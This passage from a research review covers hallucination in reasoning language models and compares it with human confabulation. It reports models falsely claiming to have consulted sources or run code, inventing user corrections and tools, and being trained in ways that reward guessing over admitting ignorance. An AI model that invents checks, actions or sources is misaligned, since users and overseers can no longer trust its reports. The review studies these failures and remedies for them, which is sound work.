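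The two studies are compatible. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, most of the text before the error was usually the model's own correct work on a problem it had already shown it could solve. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the inserted passage replaced the start of the model's own reasoning and sometimes ended with a finished answer. A model may therefore be good at rejecting a single odd step but poor at abandoning a complete and coherent line of reasoning. The trace about Mylopoulos looks more like the second case, since the invented details all agreed with one another.

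Neither study tested the recall of obscure facts, where errors are probably harder to catch. A model can check a multiplication by redoing it, but the year of an award can't be calculated, so a model that can't recall the right year has nothing to check a wrong one against.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) examines questions that take a false claim for granted. It reports that gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B seemed less inclined to backtrack from an unsupported fact than from a mistake in mathematics or logic, based on a reading of 240 responses in which one of them supported such a claim. This is an impression rather than a measured rate. Reasoning still made models slightly more accurate overall, by 2–11% on average, but the models left 37–70% of false claims unchallenged when the question assumed them most strongly.

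### When reflection reinforces an error

Models often return to an earlier claim and reconsider it, which researchers call reflection. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that reflection, which should give models a chance to correct mistakes, can also strengthen those mistakes. They wrote questions about RFCs, the documents that specify how internet protocols work, so they could check every claim against a known text. Some questions were accurate and others contained about three planted errors. They kept the questions on which the model behaved consistently over repeated attempts, then examined its reasoning traces.

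| Average per trace | Correct answers | False answers to accurate questions | False answers to questions with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Explicit reflections | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hedging words | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |
| Times each key claim appeared | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Traces that ended in false answers contained more reflection and hedging than traces that ended in correct ones. For accurate questions, they were about 37% longer, but reflection was still about 1.5 times as frequent per token. The counts alone don't show that reflection caused the errors, because a model is likely to hesitate more over questions it finds hard. Lu and colleagues base their argument mainly on individual traces in which the model questioned a claim and then became more confident in it without finding a valid reason.

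Lu and colleagues also found that the model sometimes rejected errors planted in a question and still gave a false answer. When it answered such questions falsely, it had corrected or rejected 74% of the planted errors, but it had also made about five false claims of its own per reasoning trace, some of them apparently to make its answer fit the question. The model consistently rejected the errors in only 92 of 863 misleading questions (10.7%). It consistently gave false answers to another 484, and the other 287 did not meet the researchers' criteria for either group.

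In a further experiment, they edited claims in traces that had led to false answers. The model accepted 72% of the edits but reversed its false answer in only 22.5% of cases. Earlier edits had more influence than later ones. In one case, the model accepted a correction and dropped a false claim that depended on it, but other errors remained and the answer was still wrong. Because traces may contain several related false facts, Gekhman and colleagues' audit is also limited as a measure of the harm done by a single one.

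### Repetition and answers that do not match the trace

A model can also return to the same idea without examining it at all. Yao and colleagues call this flaw repetition. They asked DeepMath-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear. The model invented a line beginning "Life is a game of fear", repeated it with small changes of wording, and never reached an answer. They also looked for think-answer mismatch, in which the final answer differs from the conclusion of the trace. A second language model judged how often each appeared among wrong responses:

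| Model | Training for reasoning | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Think-answer mismatch, SimpleQA / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both stages | 5.6% / 5.8% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 17.8% / 14.7% | 4.6% / 4.3% |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen 7B | Fine-tuning only | 9.7% / 17.9% | 1.0% / 1.7% |

These problems account for at most about 22% of any model's errors on either test. Some of them do not lead to fabricated answers, since a model that runs out of room while repeating itself gives the user no answer. The comparison is also weak evidence about which training method causes the problems, because it includes only one model for each kind of training and the models differ in size.

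Mismatches between the trace and the answer are rare, but they are a problem for anyone trying to prevent false answers by checking the trace. When a distilled model was asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, its trace ended with a hedged choice of Freddie Keppard, but its answer named Fred Hager without any hedge. Both names were wrong, since the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, although Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer.

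### Invented checks and events

Some fabrications are about what the model has done. When Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about the 2006 bail bond, the summary of its thinking described a "mental simulation" of a search, then reported that CNN, *The New York Times* and summaries of court documents all gave a figure of $2 million. The right figure was $3,000, and the model had no access to any of these sources. Google shows users a summary rather than the raw trace, so some of the wording may come from the summarizing step. In either case, the model presented its own guess as agreement between independent sources. This kind of fabrication is especially harmful because real agreement between three sources would justify confidence, which removes the model's reason to abstain.

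In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation the model said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. These claims appeared in its answers to users. OpenAI does not publish o3's raw reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model had already made the claims there.

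Models can even invent something the user did. In one experiment from *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers artificially introduced the concept "antibiotic" into a small distilled model that was supposed to write a haiku about a quark. They also warned it about the true topic. The model wrote in its trace that the user had first asked for a quark "but then corrected themselves and said antibiotics", and went on to write about antibiotics. It had noticed the conflict between the two topics but explained it with a correction the user never made. The experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens without interference, but it does show that a model can notice a conflict and still not correct its error.

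### How the risk grows with the number of claims

A longer trace usually has room for more factual claims, and each one may be false. If each of n claims is false with probability q, and the claims are independent, the probability that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false claim is 23% for a trace with 5 claims and 64% for a trace with 20. This doesn't necessarily mean that longer reasoning leads to more false answers.

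Real traces differ from this calculation in several ways. First, false claims cluster. Suppose that half of all questions are easy, with 1% of claims false, and half are hard, with 9% false. The average is still 5%, but only 52% of 20-claim traces now contain a false claim, because many of the false claims fall in the same traces. Snowballing, in which one false claim leads to another, adds to the clustering. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that in long answers from Qwen3 models, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was. The risk was 1.28 times as high in the smallest model and 2.85 times as high in the largest. Part of this increase came from some topics being harder than others. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71.

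When gpt-oss-20b wrote "2005" again and again, it was repeating one claim, so the repeats did not each add another 5% chance of error. A trace twice as long may therefore contain far fewer than twice as many separate claims.

A model can also make a false claim in its reasoning and still answer correctly. In Gekhman and colleagues' audit, 26% of the reasoning traces with a false fact on SimpleQA Verified led to a correct answer, as did 32% on EntityQuestions. When the model in Lu and colleagues' tests answered correctly, it had made few errors in its reasoning, but it kept about three quarters of them.

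Finally, models correct some of their own errors. At a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one false claim survives in a 20-claim trace falls from 64% to 40% if the model catches half of its false claims. The chance for a 5-claim trace with no corrections is 23%. The longer trace contains one false claim on average and the shorter one 0.25, so the model would have to correct three quarters of its errors in the longer trace to leave as few as in the shorter one. In Lu and colleagues' traces that ended in false answers, the model corrected or rejected 54% of its own errors when the question was accurate and 44% when it contained planted errors. The rate across all traces could be considerably higher, because these are the traces in which correction failed.

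## How training for reasoning affects guessing

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, longer thinking made several OpenAI models abstain less but made Grok-3 mini abstain more. This may be because their developers rewarded different behaviour during training. Developers usually teach a model to reason by rewarding correct final answers, which can lead to a higher average reward for guessing than for admitting ignorance.

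### Why rewarding correct answers can teach guessing

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers repeats a short cycle. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has four steps:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, with a new chain of thought each time.
2. A program gives an attempt 1 point if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 points if not.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average.
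4. It adjusts the weights so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose a correct answer scores one, while a false answer or an abstention scores zero. A model attempts a question eight times, abstaining four times and guessing four times, and one guess is right. The guesses average 0.25, above the overall average of 0.125, and the abstentions average zero. Training therefore makes guessing more likely, although three of the four guesses were false. If all four guesses had been wrong, the model would have learned nothing from the eight attempts. This reward never favours an abstention over a false guess, because both score zero.

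Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make the same argument about tests in the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, any chance of being right makes answering the better choice. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so the models learn to guess, much as students do in exams. In reinforcement learning, the incentive to guess is more direct because the score is the reward.

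A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let t be the confidence above which a model should answer, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then has an

expected score = c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only if c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2. The rule works only if the model can estimate its chances, since an overconfident model will still answer when it should abstain.

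Models can guess without long reasoning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also show that errors can begin in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Rewarding correct answers may therefore preserve or strengthen an existing tendency to guess.

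OpenAI compared two small reasoning models on SimpleQA. o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. Per 100 questions, o4-mini therefore gave 51 more answers, but only 2 more correct ones. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, o4-mini scores lower than gpt-5-thinking-mini once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 3 points, both would score lower than a model that always abstained. Because the two models have similar accuracy, a difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap in abstention. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to hallucinate less, but this comparison can't show which part of the training made the difference.

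### Abstention before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether reinforcement finetuning makes models less likely to decline to answer. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. In the standard training, every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a point.

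The models were then tested on questions that nobody could answer, such as mathematics problems with missing information and "where are all aliens located?" On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. Across four models and three sets of questions, the abstention rate after training was at most 1% in eight of the twelve cases. The models had rarely abstained before the training either, so their rates could not fall much. The scoring counted only the exact phrase "I don't know", so it missed responses that pointed out the problem in other words.

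*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions, including more than 35,000 that call for abstention. In one, the user asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The paper counted any response that expressed uncertainty or pointed out the missing information as an abstention. Two reasoning models, a distilled Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models are strongest.

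Developers trained both models to imitate written reasoning, so the drop is not direct evidence about the effect of rewards. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers published a version after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during the first two stages, in which the model learned from example responses and then from preferences between responses. It fell after the third, which rewarded correct answers to questions whose answers could be checked. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already fallen sharply in the first stage.

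Kirichenko's team also varied s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit made the model more accurate on answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, its abstention rate stayed about the same in one set of mathematics problems and fell in another. The distilled Llama followed the same trend, but raising o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects.

The traces of reasoning models often contained doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to use it to abstain. Training may therefore have weakened the link between detecting a problem and declining to answer. But detecting that a question is unanswerable differs from detecting that the model lacks the answer to an answerable one. A model can find that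 a weight is missing by reading the question carefully, but it has to assess its own memory to recognize that it cannot recall a birthday.

### False steps and invented tools

A reward for the final answer also affects the chain of thought. If a trace contains a false claim and still ends in the right answer, training makes the whole trace more likely, including the false claim. Li and Ng give three further reasons why such rewards could lead to false steps:

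- On hard questions the learning signal is erratic. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the signal's standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) times its average, or about ten times when p is 1%.
- The model has to keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, and many of these will be false.
- A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing in training moves it towards a better one.

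The first and third reasons explain why training might fail to correct a false answer, but not why it would create new ones. Training might also fail to change a model that always abstained. The second reason conflicts with other evidence. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's outputs less varied.

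Li and Ng's measurements are also mixed. On HaluEval, where models pick the true answer from two candidates, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8%. But o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three of their hallucination tests. A small distilled model scored 11.6% on HaluEval, well below the roughly 50% expected from random choice, so many of its responses were probably unusable for other reasons. R1 did better than V3 in Yao and colleagues' tests, so the result also depends on the test. Hu and colleagues say the effect of full reasoning training on hallucination is still debated.

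Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, studied a different kind of fabrication, in which a model calls a tool that does not exist or uses one that cannot do the job. They wrote requests that needed one of 296 tools and withheld that tool. Asked for the current time in a village, for instance, a model might invent a clock function and the time it supposedly returned. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct two versions of the same reinforcement learning on tool use, one with a thinking step and one without, and later tried two remedies:

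| Version of the model | Fabrication with no tools | Fabrication with an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With thinking, plus an instruction to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With thinking, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

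Yin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the thinking step, because the two versions of the training were otherwise identical. However, the model trained with thinking also learned far more about using tools, as its higher score shows. Its fabrications could come from a stronger tendency to call tools, whether or not thinking caused that tendency. Comparing the two versions at equal scores would help separate these explanations.

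Training on school mathematics alone also steadily increased tool fabrication. Those problems involve no tools, so a habit of calling tools cannot fully explain the increase. Turning on thinking in Qwen3 models, without changing their weights, usually had a smaller effect. With no tools available, the fabrication rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, a difference of four responses, and from 5.1% to 8.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model. With an irrelevant tool available, the rate rose by 21 percentage points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger one.

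The preference training taught the model to prefer admitting that a tool was missing over inventing one, and making a correct call over refusing unnecessarily. This cut fabrication substantially, but the model still fabricated more than the original model did, and it lost almost half of what it had gained on ordinary tool tasks.

### Rewarding abstention and honest confidence

Shi and colleagues' remedy was to make "I don't know" the right answer to some of the training problems. They had o3-mini remove or alter information in competition problems, replaced 10% of the training set with the results, and gave a point for abstaining on them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

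| Test | Measure | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable mathematics | Abstention rate | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions | Abstention rate | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023 (a mathematics competition) | Accuracy | 57% | 50% |

The 99% is impressive because the training included no factual questions. But Shi and colleagues did not test the model on factual questions that have answers, and a model that declined nearly every factual question would get the same score. In a sample the researchers checked, about 13% of o3-mini's altered problems were still answerable or otherwise faulty, so the training may sometimes have rewarded the wrong response. The right share of unanswerable problems also varied. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely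 changed at 10% and needed 30%, while a 50% share lowered another model's accuracy on answerable problems by about 10 points.

Another approach gives a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The penalty of 1 corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. According to *TruthRL* (2025), training that rewarded only correct answers quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero, whereas training with the three-level reward preserved a meaningful amount.

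The three-level reward can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) explains that early in training a model may attempt a question several times without ever getting it right. Among these attempts, abstentions always score above average, so the algorithm makes them more common. Once every attempt is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model stops learning from that question, even if it could have found the answer with more practice. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

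A developer can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that this improved calibration on new tasks. The choice of scoring rule affects whether the model also benefits from finding better answers. Suppose the model gives an answer that is right with probability p, states a confidence of p, and earns 1 point if the answer is correct. The Brier score subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so the expected reward is p². This grows with p, so the model earns more by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

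A logarithmic rule instead adds to the reward the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. If the best available answer has a 34% chance of being right, the expected reward is about −0.3. The model can do better by giving an impossible answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. On a simple test task, the model trained with the logarithmic rule did this. Its confidence was perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% under the Brier rule. Neither rule directly rewards abstention. The model still gives an answer, and the user or developer must decide how much confidence is enough.

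### Rewarding true claims and useful thinking

Li and Ng's remedy gives feedback on each sentence of the chain of thought. They trained models on 2,000 factual questions with relevant Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. On the factual questions, an automatic checker scored each sentence +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. True sentences could therefore gain credit and false ones lose it, whether or not the attempt reached the right answer.

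With this training, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 48% to 83% on HaluEval and from 36% to 76% on MATH-500. Much of the mathematics gain could have come from ordinary reinforcement learning, but the method also beat a version of GRPO that rewarded only final answers on both tests. Responses were about as long under both methods, but the sentence-level rewards produced more factual reasoning. Li and Ng do not report an abstention rate in their main results. On TruthfulQA, another of their tests, a noncommittal answer can count as truthful, so abstention may explain part of the improvement there. The method needs reference passages during training, and using 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 reduced the gain in mathematics.

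The reward that Chen and colleagues used to train Llama 3.1 8B to write more accurate long answers has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and B is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 if not. The weights λ and μ set the importance of the last two parts. Rewarding only the share of true claims taught the model to write short answers with few facts. Rewarding detail as well led it to add irrelevant facts. For example, when asked who Leon Wildes is, it called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third part discourages this. With all three parts, the answers became more accurate and more detailed, and they were at least as helpful as before.

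The formula penalizes doubtful claims in long answers but not in very short ones. If 20 of an answer's 25 claims are supported, the first part is 20/26, or 0.77. Adding another claim raises it only if the claim has more than a 77% chance of being supported, although the bonus for detail lowers that threshold somewhat. If the answer is a single claim, a false claim and an abstention both earn zero from the first two parts, so a guess is again the better choice unless the judging model favours abstention. Chen and colleagues' main results cover precision, detail and helpfulness, but not abstention.

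*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method meant to keep thinking from replacing right answers with wrong ones. The paper first compares Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions with thinking on and off. Thinking changed 11.7% of the answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong. For example, without thinking, the model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island, but with thinking it answered the United Kingdom.

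Their training groups six attempts with thinking and two without. A correct attempt earns 1 point and any other attempt earns −1, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. Suppose three of the six attempts with thinking are right, and so are both attempts without it. The group's average is 0.25, so a right answer with thinking is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 1.25 below. If the group contained only the attempts with thinking, the average would be 0, so a right answer would be 1 above it and a wrong one 1 below. The training therefore discourages thinking on questions that the model answers better directly.

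Average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B, and mathematics scores rose slightly. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions brought gains of only 0.5 and 0.3 points. Oddly, Qwen3-8B gained about 44 correct answers on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified but only about 34 on all 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, from which the smaller set is drawn. Wang and colleagues did not report abstention rates. Their reward gives −1 to both abstentions and false answers, so it encourages guessing as much as a simple reward for correct answers does.

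### How much of the difference comes from length

Rewards probably explain more of the gap between reasoning models than thinking time does. o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini had similar accuracy on SimpleQA, but their rates of wrong answers differed by 49 percentage points. When Zhao and colleagues made the same model think for longer, the clearest changes ranged from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 25. This comparison is rough because the two OpenAI models may also differ in size and in how long they think. Experiments that change only the training are better evidence. Replacing a tenth of the training problems raised abstention on unanswerable mathematics problems from 8% to 85%, and Li and Ng improved the factuality of reasoning without noticeably changing its length.

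Length still matters, since several models fabricated more when they thought longer with the same weights. But its effect may depend on what the model learned to do with the extra text. In one of Shi and colleagues' problems, someone erases one number from a list of consecutive integers, and the problem gives the average of the rest but neither the first number nor how many there are. After standard training, the model assumed in its chain of thought that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, it worked through the algebra, found that the missing information left many possible answers, and said it did not know.

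## Human confabulation as a failure to check what memory produces

People who confabulate sincerely make false statements about the past, present or future. Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, calls this "honest lying". Neurologists and psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly in patients with brain damage. Many researchers think that the patient's memory produces wrong material, as everyone's sometimes does, and that the patient then fails to check it. These researchers disagree about which check fails and how early it normally happens.

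### A marriage of four months

Moscovitch published part of a 1987 interview with HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread damage to both frontal lobes after a brain haemorrhage. Scans showed no damage to his temporal lobes, which contain structures essential for storing new memories.

HW said that he had been married for about four months. He correctly said that he had four children and gave roughly the right ages for the eldest (32) and the youngest (22). When the interviewer asked how this was possible, HW laughed and said that he and his wife had adopted them. The interviewer then told him that his record showed a marriage of more than 30 years. HW found this very strange and still believed that he had been married for about four months. He also gave his parents' current ages, although both had died years before.

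Moscovitch calls the four months a primary confabulation because it was HW's honest first answer to a question. The adoption was a secondary confabulation, which reconciled that answer with something HW knew to be true.

Patients are often indifferent when someone corrects them, but they can be stubborn when they are acting on a false belief. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was a patient in Schnider's hospital and believed she worked there. She repeatedly left therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see.

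Most confabulations sound ordinary. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a patient, MG, who told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. In one study by the same group, bizarre or implausible stories made up less than 5% of confabulations. Patients more often report an old routine, such as going to work, as something they did yesterday.

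A confabulation can be true by chance, according to *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*. If a patient who always claims to have had soup for lunch did have soup today, the claim is true, but the patient does not remember the meal.

### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

*Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the usual distinction between two types to the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer in 1901. In today's terms, patients produce provoked confabulations in response to questions or memory tests, and spontaneous ones without any prompt. Healthy people sometimes produce the provoked kind too. Schnider divides confabulations more finely:

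- Intrusions are wrong items in a memory test, such as a word that was not on the list.
- Momentary confabulations are false statements in conversation, usually in reply to a question.
- Fantastic confabulations have no plausible basis in reality and occur mainly in severe confusion, dementia or psychosis.
- Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations are false ideas that patients act on. These patients also have amnesia and are confused about the date, where they are or why they are there.

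Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous Confabulation and the Adaptation of Thought to Ongoing Reality*, notes that many researchers treat spontaneous confabulation as a more severe form of the provoked kind. His results suggest the two are separate problems. Intrusions occurred independently of the other forms, and only a small share of patients with momentary confabulations also confused past and present reality. A theory that explains one form well may therefore explain another badly.

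### Judging where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed the idea of reality monitoring in 1981. Memories do not come with labels that show whether they record an event, a dream or a plan, so people have to infer this from the memory itself. Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place. Memories of imagined events usually contain more traces of the mental effort that went into them. In 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended the idea to source monitoring, which covers any judgement about a memory's origin, such as which of two friends told a story. On their account, a person goes through three steps:

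1. A cue brings a memory to mind, along with some of its details.
2. The person makes a quick and mostly automatic judgement about its source from those details.
3. Sometimes the person also reasons about whether the memory fits with other things they know.

For example, a man who has vividly pictured locking his front door may at first remember doing it. If he then recalls that he left by the back door, he can correct the mistake. He will confabulate if the vivid details mislead him at the second step and he skips the third or does it carelessly.

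Confabulating patients do mix up the sources of their memories. HW once took Moscovitch for an insurance salesman after the two had discussed a friend who was one. Schnider reports that patients who have only talked about an event may later recall it as if they had lived through it.

However, Johnson and two colleagues found in 1997 that patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate were as poor at source monitoring as one who did, so poor source monitoring cannot be enough to cause confabulation. Schnider reaches the same conclusion, and points out that laboratory tests of source memory require deliberate effort, while healthy people seem to know without effort what belongs to the present. But the published comparison includes only one confabulating patient, and Schnider's data on this point are unpublished.

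### Searching memory and checking the result

Moscovitch argues that the problem lies in strategic retrieval, the deliberate part of remembering. Some cues bring back a memory automatically, as when a song recalls a particular summer. A question such as "What did you do two weekends ago?" usually takes more work:

1. The person uses general knowledge to narrow the search, for example by working out the date and what was happening around then.
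2. This provides a better cue, which brings up a memory automatically.
3. The person checks whether the memory answers the question and agrees with other things they know.
4. If it does not, they search again or give up.

Damage to these processes can cause two kinds of error. If a patient does not start a proper search, no answer comes, which Moscovitch says is the most common error. If a poor search brings up the wrong memory and the patient does not check it, the patient confabulates. HW knew he had grown-up children, so a check at the third step should have ruled out a marriage of four months.

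Burgess and Shallice proposed similar stages in 1996 after asking healthy people to think aloud while recalling everyday events. In their account, a person specifies what to look for, retrieves a candidate memory and checks it.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that the main fault is in retrieval, not storage. First, patients confabulate about events from long before their brain damage, which they would have stored normally. Second, some patients with frontal damage can recall details well once they have found a memory. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews a study in which people chose one moment from a past event and described it. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes gave as much detail as healthy people, but patients with damage around the hippocampus,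 a structure in the temporal lobe that is essential for memory, could not.

In 2006 Gilboa and colleagues, including Moscovitch, added a fast, intuitive check to the theory. Before any deliberate checking, people have a "feeling of rightness" about whether a memory fits the question. If a wrong memory feels right, the patient has no reason to examine it further, which would help explain why confabulating patients are often so sure of themselves.

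Schnider's main objection is that patients who acted on their confabulations did no worse on tests of executive functions than equally forgetful patients who did not confabulate. Executive functions are the abilities to plan, switch between tasks and control responses. Dalla Barba and La Corte likewise conclude that executive problems are neither necessary nor sufficient for confabulation. These findings count against the idea that confabulation is simply amnesia combined with poor general self-control, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that one specific memory check fails. Moscovitch points out that standard executive tests mainly detect damage to the outer sides of the frontal lobes, while confabulation usually involves the lower middle part.

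Dalla Barba and La Corte also object on philosophical grounds. A theory that says the frontal lobes search through memories and pick out the true ones has to explain how they tell which are true. Otherwise it only moves the problem to a little person inside the head. Moscovitch's third step partly answers this, because comparing a memory with other knowledge does not require knowing in advance whether the memory is true.

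### A filter for what belongs to the present

Schnider thinks that behaviourally spontaneous confabulation comes from a failure much earlier in remembering. He tests for it with a picture task. People see a long series of pictures, some of them repeated, and say whether each one has already appeared in that series. They then do the task again with the same pictures. In the second run every picture looks familiar, so familiarity no longer shows whether a picture has already appeared in that run.

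Healthy people find this easy. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016) reports that 19 volunteers correctly recognized more than 96% of first appearances in the second run as new to that run. Patients who act on confabulations do much worse in the second run than in the first, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes. They more often mistake pictures seen only in an earlier run for repeats within the current one. Equally amnesic patients who do not confabulate show no such increase.

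Recordings of healthy people's brain activity suggest when the distinction takes place. The response to a picture's first appearance in the second run differed from the response to all other pictures after 200–300 milliseconds. Signals linked to recognizing a picture came later, at 400–600 milliseconds. Schnider therefore proposes this sequence:

1. A memory or thought becomes active.
2. Within 300 milliseconds, a region at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes) signals if it does not belong to the present.
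3. The person becomes aware of its content, already sensing whether it concerns the here and now.

If the second step fails, an old memory feels like a current fact. The retired psychiatrist remembers having patients to see and feels that those appointments are today.

Other findings support this account. The patients usually have damage in that region or in areas directly connected to it, and the region becomes active in healthy people during the second run. As individual patients improved on the task, they also stopped confabulating and again knew where they were. Schnider links the filter to extinction, an animal's ability to stop expecting a reward that no longer comes. In one experiment, patients predicted which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused past and present learned the rule as well as other amnesic patients, but had more trouble switching to the other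 face when the target moved.

Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" within 300 milliseconds. This objection only partly applies, because Schnider's filter checks whether the memory applies now, not whether the dinner took place. It is harder to answer their objection that the picture task tests confusion between series shown minutes apart, while patients confuse the present with habits from decades ago.

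Schnider also acknowledges several limits. Most people with typical orbitofrontal damage never develop lasting confusion of this kind, and the task may predict it poorly when researchers select patients by a single disease rather than by the severity of their amnesia. The filter does not explain most momentary confabulations. Gilboa and colleagues found patients who failed both Schnider's task and another that required them to tell very similar items apart, so these two problems may overlap in confabulating patients.

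### An early warning and a conscious check

Turner and Coltheart (2010) combined an early and a later check in a single account of confabulation and delusion. First, an unconscious process marks doubtful thoughts for closer attention. Then the person consciously evaluates them. An unmarked thought feels true, and the person normally accepts it.

On this view, a patient can reason well and still confabulate, because nothing prompts them to reason about the false memory. But HW's case seems to involve both stages, because he kept his belief even after the interviewer gave him a very good reason to reconsider. His conscious evaluation may also have been faulty, or his feeling of being right may have been too strong for the evidence to overcome.

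The early stage is difficult to test. If confabulation is the only sign that the warning has failed, the theory explains little. Researchers need a separate measure of the warning, as Schnider has for his filter.

### Filling gaps, wishful thinking and a disturbed sense of time

*Confabulations (II)*, a review of the main theories, describes as outdated the idea that patients invent memories to fill gaps and avoid embarrassment. The best-known evidence against this idea comes from questions that almost nobody could answer, such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" If patients filled every gap, they should invent an answer, but most say "I don't know", as healthy people do.

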